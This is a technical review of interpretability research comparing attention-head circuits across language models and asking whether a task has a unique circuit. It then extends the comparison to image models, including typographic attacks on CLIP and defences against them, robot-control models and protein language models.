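Judging by attention alone, a researcher could easily have called Pythia's strongest candidate a name mover. It attends about 20 times as much to the recipient as to the giver, a much sharper preference than any head shows in the other two models. But removing Pythia's name-mover candidates improved accuracy, and by little more than removing some random sets of heads did. Xu's general classification puts the strongest candidate among the heads that attend to the first token.

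The opposite mistake is also possible. Xu's test would probably have ruled out GPT-2 small's three name movers, because the backup heads compensate when they are removed.

Something similar may have happened in Pythia. Performance fell by 33 points when the S-inhibition candidates alone were removed. It fell by 53 points when the name-mover candidates were removed with them, and the model then favoured the wrong name on average. So the name-mover candidates seem to contribute once the S-inhibition candidates are gone. This also counts against Xu's suggestion that Pythia determines the answer before its late layers and that the name-mover candidates merely read it out.

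The apparent differences between the three models also depend on the measure. When measured by logit difference instead of accuracy, OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates matter too. Heads that attend to the giver's name then matter in all three models, as they do in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. These heads may be the part of the IOI circuit that carries over best to other models.

### How different the models really are

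Previous-token heads are the most important group in five of the 12 combinations. On the task about where people live, they rank first in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowers performance by similar amounts, 32 and 38 points. Xu's conclusion that no two combinations share the same most important group of heads with a similar effect therefore seems too strong.

Greater-than is a better example of real divergence between models. Removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, OLMo's by about 1 and OLMoE's by 5, while removing random sets of heads from the same layers made almost no difference in any of the models. OLMo's heads still had some effect, since removing them reduced the logit difference in favor of later years from 5 to about 3.

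Xu also notices that previous-token heads come first in OLMoE on every task except IOI, and suggests that other models that use MLP blocks selectively may also rely on these heads. This is a guess, since the comparison includes only one such model, and Xu proposes testing it on others, such as Mixtral.

Removing Pythia's previous-token heads had the largest effect on IOI, an 82-point loss, but this result has no ten-draw control. Removing the same heads had no effect on Pythia's greater-than accuracy, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the loss.

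A harder problem is that each model comes from a single training run. In the companion paper, Xu trained a small model six times from different random starting points, and its induction heads formed in different places each time. Nobody knows whether Pythia 1B, if retrained from a different starting point, would still depend mainly on previous-token heads for IOI. The differences between the three models might reflect their design or training data, but might also be partly due to chance. Even one trained model can contain more than one set of connections that does the task, as Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

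Simpler mechanisms have carried over more reliably. Xu's companion paper reports that a group of three to six induction heads was necessary for copying in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to a circuit with more than one type of head. In Qwen2.5, it finds heads that encode which of several hidden contexts a sequence comes from, and induction heads that depend on them. Repeating some of the experiments on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3 families, again with random heads as a control, gave largely the same results. The context heads were identified by what their outputs encode instead of by attention pattern, which may have helped the results carry over.

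IOI may also allow more solutions than copying does. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models only on a symbolic version of the task. A model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs solved it perfectly. The model didn't have to process English or predict other text, so it is a poor guide to what a full language model would do. But the task's logic evidently doesn't require seven classes of head spread over many layers. Some of GPT-2 small's circuit probably reflects what else the model had to learn, and a protein model has to learn very different things.

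### Conflicting scores for GPT-2 small

Xu left GPT-2 small out of the comparison, saying it can't do IOI. According to "Pattern Selectivity", the model predicts the right name as the next token on only 13 percent of prompts, and gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 57 percent. Wang and colleagues reported much higher scores, as did Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a forum post, gives another count over about 9 million sentences, made from every combination of the original names, places and objects in templates with one of the two name orders.

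| Source | Sentences | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | Right name scores above wrong name | 99.3% |
| *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* | About 9 million | Right name scores above wrong name | 98.7% |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | Model continues with the right name | 79.7% |
| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* | One template | Right name scores above wrong name | 57% |
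| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* | One template | Right name is the top next token | 13% |

The gap between 99 and 80 percent comes mostly from how performance is measured, since the model can rank the right name above the wrong one and still continue with some other word. The lower score also varies with the prompts used, from 79.7 to 85.7 percent across five samples of 300.

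The measure can't explain the 57 percent, because Wang and colleagues used the same one. The prompts are a more likely cause. "Pattern Selectivity" prints its template with a space after the final "to". GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows it, so the usual token for "Mary" begins with a space and is unlikely to come after a prompt that already ends in one. Xu also chose names and objects that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but does not mention checking them for GPT-2. Neither explanation is certain. The space could be a typing error, and the other three models did well on the same template.

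The 57 percent figure is the outlier, whatever its cause. GPT-2 small solves IOI in the sense that it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, though less reliably for some names than others. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the logit difference averages just 0.02. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large make far fewer mistakes, giving the wrong name the higher logit in 0.044 percent and 0.064 percent of the 9 million sentences, respectively.

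The low score limited Xu's study, because GPT-2 small is the model whose IOI circuit researchers know best. Running the same selection and ablation on that model, with prompts that suit its tokenizer, would show whether the method can recover a circuit already worked out by hand.

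## Whether a task has only one circuit

Comparing circuits across models assumes that each model has a definite circuit for the task. Chen and colleagues dispute the usual assumption that a language model performs each task with one internal mechanism, or nearly one, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Researchers rely on this hypothesis when they score a search method by how well it recovers a known circuit or by how small a circuit it can find.

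Variengien, who helped find the IOI circuit, has called it probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but he said that many more paths matter and that there is no good way to describe them briefly.

### Searching again for a different circuit

Chen and colleagues built on DiscoGP, a mask-learning method introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). Edge pruning lets the removed connections carry counterfactual values, which still contain much of the information in the sentence. DiscoGP sets the removed connections to zero, so the circuit has to work alone. A circuit that can is called a sheaf. The argument for this stricter requirement is that circuits from patching methods such as ACDC usually fail when isolated.

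DiscoGP gives each edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. To find a different circuit, Chen and colleagues run the search again with a penalty on the set $R$ of edges that earlier searches chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

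The fidelity term rewards right answers, and the sum over all edges $E$ favours small circuits. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The last term penalises reusing edges, but the search can still reuse an edge if the benefit outweighs the penalty. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between these terms.

In GPT-2 small, this produced the two IOI circuits with 4.1 percent overlap:

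| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means scoring the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, or 4.1 percent. On eight other grammar and coding benchmarks, the overlap was between 5.1 and 11.0 percent.

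Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. For IOI, though, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and A and B share twice that many. Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points shared 292 edges, an overlap of 18.5 percent, where chance would give about 27 edges. Ordinary searches therefore agree to some extent, and it took the penalty to bring the overlap down to 4.1 percent.

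Chen and colleagues call this agreement an "illusion of algorithmic consistency", because it shrinks as the number of runs grows. After 20 runs without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, only 11 did, and the 20 circuits together covered 7,382 edges, about 23 percent of the model's total. But a circuit of just 11 shared edges got more than 90 percent of the sentences right.

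### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched within those 11 edges and found three that reach 86.7 percent accuracy on their own. These connect the input to the first MLP, the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is an odd component of the three-edge circuit, since it is a negative name mover and normally lowers the score of the right answer, "Mary". But nothing in this circuit reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every word so far. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, "John", which occurs twice, loses about twice as much as "Mary". The circuit could therefore produce the right answer without finding the repetition or copying a name.

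If that is right, the three edges are a subgraph that happens to give the right answer when everything else is set to zero, rather than a condensed version of what GPT-2 small normally does. One could check this by testing the three-edge circuit on sentences that also mention Mary twice, where it should lose its preference.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

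| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

So no single edge is indispensable. But cutting one edge already breaks the chain, so it is puzzling that cutting a second causes a large drop. The drop must involve other routes through the same parts.

As a group, the three edges look essential. Removing them cut the accuracy of circuits from earlier searches to 52.3 percent, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit that reached 80 percent. But when Chen and colleagues split the IOI sentences by name order, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three edges. They conclude that the edges seem essential only when researchers treat IOI as a single task.

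However, splitting the sentences makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in sentences with one name order and the second in sentences with the other, so a circuit could pick the name in that position without detecting any repetition. The new IOI circuits may therefore show a different way to do an easier task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the choice of sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, circuits found on an equal mixture of two tasks worked for both, whereas circuits found on either task alone did not.

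### Whether the model uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from backup name movers, which compensate when an ablation removes the main name movers. They say their alternative circuits are all present and active in the undamaged model. But their main tests run each circuit with everything else set to zero, which shows what the circuit can do alone rather than what it normally contributes.

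The paper's figures also make it unlikely that A and B are independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93 percent) in place. If B were a separate working mechanism, the model should still do the task, but its accuracy falls to 46 percent. Perhaps the few shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail, so it biases the search against any circuit that has a working alternative.

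A learned intervention can also create effects that the model never produces by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how patching a single direction in an MLP's activations can do this. Some directions vary with the input but have no effect on the output, while others would affect the output but normally don't vary. Patching a mixture of the two uses the variation in the first to activate the second. In an IOI example cited by *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching such a direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole MLP changed it by 8 percent. Learning a mask over edges is a different operation with a similar risk, because the search chooses edges for their effect on the answer. Training the same kind of mask on networks with random weights, as in *Break It Down* (2023), would again be a useful control.

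How much the circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated edge pruning from different random starts, and repeated ACDC with the heads of each layer in a different order:

| Search | Removed edges carry | Circuit must match | Average edges | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | Counterfactual values | The right name | 320 | 35 (11%) |
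| Edge pruning | Counterfactual values | All next-word probabilities | 499 | 226 (45%) |
| ACDC | Counterfactual values | All next-word probabilities | 353 | 174 (49%) |
| ACDC | Zeros | All next-word probabilities | 2,195 | 302 (14%) |

Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to match all the probabilities makes edge pruning keep edges that serve general prediction instead of IOI. They may be right, but a circuit that has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour also has fewer ways to succeed. Circuits varied most when they only had to rank two names correctly with the rest of the model switched off. Even under the strictest conditions, only about half of an average circuit recurred in every run.

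### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that keeping an edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's output scores on a given prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose a model has $E$ edges and a circuit uses $s$ of them. Each edge changes any score by at most $B$, and differences smaller than $\delta$ don't matter. Over a set of prompts with $D$ scores in total, two different circuits must have nearly the same effect if

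$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

The left side counts the possible circuits, and the right side is an upper limit on the number of distinguishable results. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must share a result. A stricter version of the condition guarantees that two circuits with little overlap share a result. Differences in the scores don't change the model's answers if they are less than half the gap between the top answer and the runner-up.

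This makes non-uniqueness plausible but doesn't establish it for IOI. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other; the proof assumes that they also agree with the full model. The condition also becomes harder to meet with every added prompt. The proof counts one edge per head and MLP, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small. If each score had 100 distinguishable values, the condition could hold for at most 22 scores. With the roughly 32,500 edges used in the experiments and circuits of 1,000 edges, the limit would be about 970. The assumption that effects add up is also strong, since heads in a transformer change what later heads attend to.

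*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs on logic functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. These numbers grew quickly with network size. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the alternatives, and these explanations were not identifiable even though the search was exhaustive. Better search algorithms alone would therefore not solve the problem, but tests on more kinds of input might rule out some of the alternatives.

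### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges compute different things. They used a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

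The circuits looked slightly specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5 percent on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6 percent. Repeating the search within a band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges specific to one band seem to be interchangeable additions that help with copying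 in general. EAP-IG found quite different edges, but its circuits had no consistent advantage on their own band either.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for circuits from repeated searches on one rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

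Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". Edges found for one frequency band again helped almost as much on the other bands.

This is good evidence that Pythia copies rare and common words in the same way, but not that every task has only one mechanism. Copying may be a task for which the model learned a single method. One test is also less informative than it sounds. The researchers swapped the running sum at the final position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94 percent of the time. That figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then the running sum may already contain the answer, so swapping it would change the output whichever mechanism the model had used.

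Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out several independent pathways in the model, and they didn't test methods that learn masks, such as DiscoGP. So they haven't shown that Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B implement the same mechanism, only that a difference in edges isn't enough to conclude otherwise. A more direct test would be to run A and B on sentences where different algorithms give different answers, such as those in which both names occur twice. If the two circuits failed on different sentences, they would probably be computing different things.

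### Heads, edges and neurons

Whether two circuits look alike also depends on the level of comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits with a strict test that kept only the chosen edges and a looser one that kept every outgoing edge from any part that contributed at least one chosen edge. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions scored about 12 percent on the strict test and about 97 percent on the looser one. A short list of heads can therefore seem to explain a task when much of the performance depends on connections that the search discarded.

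The two IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues also overlap more when compared by whole parts, at 64 percent. But each circuit uses around 70 percent of the parts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 percent, so the higher figure is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits of heads and MLPs with circuits of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG, the parts that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89 percent of the circuit for any one example. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. These circuits consisted largely of MLPs that many tasks need. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but recurring neurons typically made up only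 4 percent of the circuit for any one example.

The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and another method found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

### What this means for comparisons across domains

If a model has many circuits for a task, a mismatch between a text circuit and a protein circuit is weak evidence that the two models work differently, since two searches of the same model might also disagree. A match is also weak evidence that they work alike. Chen and colleagues added one term to the loss to steer their search away from known edges, and a researcher could just as easily steer a search towards a circuit that resembles the one in GPT-2 small. That circuit might perform well on its own even if the protein model never works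 that way. This is already a practical issue outside text, since *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to models of speech.

If one mechanism underlies the different circuits, comparing lists of edges could hide the similarity. Comparing heads could make circuits look more alike than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI heads kept their general roles but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates.

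In both cases, researchers need to know how much circuits vary between repeated searches of one model before they can interpret a difference between two models. Measuring this takes a lot of computing, since the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors. Comparing what information moves through the model, and what happens when an intervention changes that information, is also more useful than comparing particular edges. For example, researchers could adapt the claim that information about which name occurred twice reaches the final position to a repeated segment in a protein and test it there, but they could not do this with a list of 1,158 edges in GPT-2 small.

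## Circuits in image and robot-control models

ACDC, a method for finding circuits in text models by testing connections one at a time, also finds small circuits in image transformers. Żukowska and colleagues adapted it to ViT-B, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with written descriptions.

### Adapting the search to images

A class circuit is a set of edges that lets the model recognise one kind of object, such as a zebra. The search for it works as follows:

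1. Take 128 photographs of zebras that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make a counterfactual version of each photograph, using software that outlines the zebra, erases it and fills the gap with plausible background.
3. Prune edge by edge, as ACDC does in text, dropping an edge if the score for "zebra" barely changes when it carries its value from the photograph without the zebra.

The filled-in background keeps the counterfactual close to an ordinary photograph, so the model isn't reacting to a strange hole. But it also means the circuit can leave out background cues. An edge that responds to savannah grass carries much the same information in both images, so the search will drop it even if the model relies on grass to recognise zebras.

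Żukowska and colleagues also simplified the graph by merging the query, key and value inputs of all the heads in a layer into one node, while keeping the heads' outputs separate. This cuts the number of edges in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads from about 32,500 to 2,041. But the resulting circuit can't show which head in a layer uses an earlier component's output, or whether that output affects where the head attends or what it copies. The account of IOI depends on this detail because the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries.

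The measure changed too, because a photograph of a zebra has no single obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one. The vision study's "target logit difference" seems to be the change in the right class's logit when the search removes an edge. For OpenCLIP, that logit is the similarity between the model's vectors for the image and the class name. Żukowska and colleagues chose a threshold for each class that kept more than 80 percent of performance, and judged the finished circuits by accuracy.

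### Small circuits, but only from the slow search

In ViT-B, the circuits classified nearly all images of their class correctly with roughly 200 edges, fewer than 10 percent of the total. Equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the best of the gradient methods, had about ten times as many edges. Plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The results for OpenCLIP were similar.

This is quite different from IOI in GPT-2 small, where EAP and exact patching scored almost the same. One possible reason is that erasing an object changes many patches of the image at once, and gradients predict the effects of large changes poorly. Another is that the slow search tests each edge in a model that has already lost others, so it can detect when one edge compensates for another, whereas EAP scores every edge in the intact model. Patching each edge exactly in the intact model would help separate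 these explanations, but Żukowska and colleagues didn't include that test.

The accuracy figures are also easy to achieve, because they cover only images of the target class. A circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score 100 percent. A better test is whether circuits can distinguish between classes. When Żukowska and colleagues merged the OpenCLIP circuits for two classes, the combined circuit could tell the two classes apart without further training, which would not be possible if each circuit had a fixed output.

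### What the class circuits leave unexplained

Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit 20 times for each class, using a new sample of images each time, to see how much the circuits varied. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60 to 80 percent of the edges that appeared in either. Two random circuits, each with 10 percent of the model's edges, would share about 5 percent by the same measure. Agreement improved steadily as the samples grew from 8 to 128 images, so some of the variation probably came from the choice of images. Żukowska and colleagues think the rest reflects redundancy in the model.

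These circuits overlap more with one another than the text circuits found by repeated mask learning, which shared 18.5 percent of their edges on IOI. The comparison is rough because the text graph had 16 times as many edges and the search replaced removed edges with zeros.

Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both image models, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the searches. This matters for anyone looking in a vision model for the types of head familiar from language models, because the edges that recur reliably mostly start at other components.

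Circuits for similar objects overlapped more. The circuit for Pembroke corgis resembled the one for Cardigan corgis, and the circuit for revolvers resembled those for rifles. But knowing which edges the circuits for two dog breeds share doesn't explain how the model recognises a dog. Żukowska and colleagues don't break the computation into steps, as the IOI account does. A short description may not exist, since recognising a corgi could depend on many visual cues rather than one rule.

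### Misleading words in images

CLIP models such as OpenCLIP can recognise text in images, which makes them easy to fool. If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, the model may classify it as a goose. This behaviour is easier to study than ordinary recognition because researchers know the wrong answer in advance and can use the same photograph without the word as a counterfactual.

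Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 words that often fooled OpenCLIP, then tried to block them. For each part of a circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the word, which gave a direction $v$. When the model processed new images, they removed the portion of each patch's activation $h$ that pointed in this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha \max\!\left(0, \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right) v$$

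The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this intervention, known as steering. An attack succeeds if the model gives the written word as its answer.

| Added text | Attack success | Accuracy with added text | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

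Attack success drops sharply partly because the table uses steering strengths chosen to cut it by 90 percent. The effect on clean accuracy is more informative. Accuracy fell only slightly for the first two kinds of text, but by 7 points for words around the border. Steering the same number of random edges reduced accuracy by a similar amount but protected much less against the attack, which is good evidence that the circuits carry the misleading information.

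Steering random edges worked better in a second test than in the first. The second test used captions with added words for weapons and other dangers. OpenCLIP wrongly ranked these captions among the best matches for 11.7 percent of harmless photographs. Steering the circuit for assault rifles reduced this to 5.2 percent, and steering random edges reduced it to 9.1 percent. So about 40 percent of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

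Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the same weakness to individual heads in *Dyslexify*. They focused on the class token, an extra token that gathers a summary of the image, and ranked heads by the share of its attention to the image that went to patches containing text. They removed heads in that order, skipping any whose removal didn't help and stopping before clean accuracy fell by a full point. In a ViT-B version of CLIP, removing 8 of the 144 heads raised accuracy on images with misleading words from 47 to 67 percent. In four larger models, they removed between 4.5 and 10.1 percent of the heads.

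The head with the highest score in ViT-B attended more to images that contained text, and on ordinary photographs it seemed to respond to watermarks. Gradually turning the selected heads' attention away from the image gradually weakened the attacks. Removing the heads cut ViT-B's accuracy on a word-reading test from about 56 to 25 percent, as expected if they help the model read. The method was a slightly worse defence than using software to find and blur the text.

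Attention patterns can mislead in image models, as they can in text models. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, point out that a head may attend to a word but pass on something else. They therefore trained auxiliary networks to split each head's output into features, and looked for heads whose features responded to text. Suppressing these heads raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6 to 82.4 percent on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1 point. When they reran the method from "Dyslexify", accuracy reached 63.7 percent.

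Even so, the name "text-reading head" may overstate what these heads do. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads in their smallest model hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), so these heads seem to detect the look of writing, whether or not it forms words. In the same model, a blank border predicted which heads mattered about as well as real text did, so some of them may also respond to borders. Borders without text were much less informative in a larger model.

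The studies appear to disagree about where the model handles text, but their results may be compatible. Żukowska and colleagues could block attacks by steering only early layers, whereas the heads that Hufe and colleagues found were in the second half of the model. Żukowska and colleagues changed the activations at every patch, while Hufe and colleagues changed only what heads wrote to the class token. Perhaps the model first builds up information about a word at the patches that contain it, and later heads copy this information to the class token. This would resemble how name movers copy names in GPT-2 small, but none of these studies traced the whole route.

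### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In π0.5 and GR00T, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second transformer, the action expert, generates the movements. The output is a series of continuous values, so researchers cannot measure the logit of a correct word.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used the model's training error instead. The action expert starts from random noise $x_0$ and learns to predict the change that would turn it into the demonstrated movement $x_1$. If its prediction is $v_\theta$, the error is

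$$\lVert v_\theta - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of simulated household tasks and changed only the instruction. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. Then they estimated how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the effect, using attribution patching on all layers and activation patching on some. In both cases they patched the combined attention output of a whole layer, so their results can't show whether a few heads are enough.

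GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but only weakly to requests for absent objects. In GR00T, asking for an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym for one that was. GR00T was more sensitive to changes in nouns, and π0.5 to changes in verbs.

A strong reaction to an instruction doesn't show that a model understood it. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the model's prediction with the original demonstration, so if the demonstration went left and a robot told "right" correctly went right, they would have recorded a large error.

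Attribution patching, the fast approximation of activation patching, was again unreliable in one of the models. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with activation patching results in GR00T, but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions, it predicted almost no effect in four layers of π0.5 where activation patching had a large one. The detailed ranking of layers and instructions for π0.5 is therefore doubtful, and researchers using attribution patching on a new kind of model should first check a sample of its estimates against activation patching.

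Whether a robot needs the instruction depends partly on the scene. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested five models, including π0.5 and an earlier version of GR00T. These are some of the success rates with and without an instruction:

| Model | Goal fairly clear from the scene | Goal ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |

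When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from each model's late layers with over 99 percent accuracy. The models evidently encode information about the instruction that they often don't act on.

Grant and colleagues also extended activation patching to whole episodes. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. The robot followed the path of the first task in 99.6 percent of 1,968 trials. In all 50 trials on a real arm, the robot reached for an object's old position after the researchers had moved the object. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions. But they inserted the activations in the last two layers of an 18-layer action expert, where the model may have nearly finished computing the movement.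 Replaying a nearly finished movement would send the arm to the old position regardless of how the model had chosen that movement.

When the five models were given no instruction, editing activations in their vision-language part restored the choice of goal in four of them, while random edits of the same size did not.

The closest thing to evidence about individual heads comes from training. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected 20 of the 144 heads in the language part of π0 and π0.5, choosing those with similar outputs in situations calling for similar movements. They then trained only those heads' queries and the MLPs in the same layers, using 20 demonstrations per task. After this training, π0.5 placed a marker in a mug in 72.5 percent of trials, compared with 62.5 percent after training that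 covered all the heads. The selective method also did better on most of the other tasks.

The MLPs were essential to this result. In a separate comparison on the same task, training only the queries gave 10 percent success, against 80 percent with the MLPs included. The choice of heads also seems to matter, since 20 heads chosen by how much disrupting them hurt performance gave only 15 percent, even with their MLPs included. But all the other heads kept working, so the experiment identifies useful places to train the model, and the robot may still need many more heads to do the task. To find out whether 20 are enough, researchers would have to ablate the other 124 and check whether the robot still puts the marker in the mug.

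## Attention-head circuits in protein models

Researchers have traced individual attention heads more closely in protein models than in image or robot-control models. Pomerants and colleagues studied how ESM-3 and ESM-C fill in a hidden amino acid by copying it from another part of the protein. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied how the much smaller ESM2-8M predicts a protein's first amino acid.

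Filling in a repeated segment is the protein task most like copying text, so it is where induction heads are most likely to carry over from text models. Finding them there would provide little evidence about tasks with nothing to copy, such as predicting the start of a protein.

### Looking up the other copy

Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, because an error in copying DNA can duplicate part of a gene. The two copies then mutate separately, so the stretches are often similar rather than identical.

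Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, tested whether ESM2 fills a gap in a repeated protein segment by using the other copy or only general patterns in proteins. When they hid one amino acid in a single short segment, ESM2 spread its prediction over several bulky amino acids, including the correct one, tryptophan. When they appended a second copy of the segment, ESM2 predicted tryptophan with near certainty. Hiding the matching position in the second copy made the prediction uncertain again, while hiding a different position did not.

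The researchers then replaced the tryptophan in the second copy with lysine, which fits badly at that point in the protein, and ESM2 predicted lysine. The result was the same across several thousand segments and with random sequences, so the model evidently copies from the matching position even when other patterns it has learned favour a different answer.

Attention seems to help protein models become certain of their predictions when a segment repeats. CARP, which uses convolutions instead, became as certain as an attention-based model only when the repeated segment was shorter than about 70 amino acids. Kantroo and colleagues compared the attention-based model's behaviour to that of induction heads, but they did not examine its internal workings, and they warned that the circuit might differ in a model that reads in both directions.

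### Three tasks and a counterfactual

Pomerants and colleagues looked for the circuit in ESM-3 and ESM-C, using three versions of the task:

| Task | Input | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 200 random amino acids, with one segment of 10 to 30 occurring twice | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Identical | Natural proteins with two identical segments | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate | Natural proteins whose two segments differ at up to half of their positions | 79.0% | 79.7% |

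In the approximate task, the hidden amino acid is the same in both copies, but an amino acid next to it differs. Copying therefore still gives the right answer.

In one of their examples, the first copy is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG and the second is KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, where each letter is an amino acid. The blank should be V, for valine. For the counterfactual, they replaced each amino acid in the second copy with a likely evolutionary substitute, using a standard scoring table called BLOSUM62. The result was RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA, which has isoleucine (I) in place of the valine.

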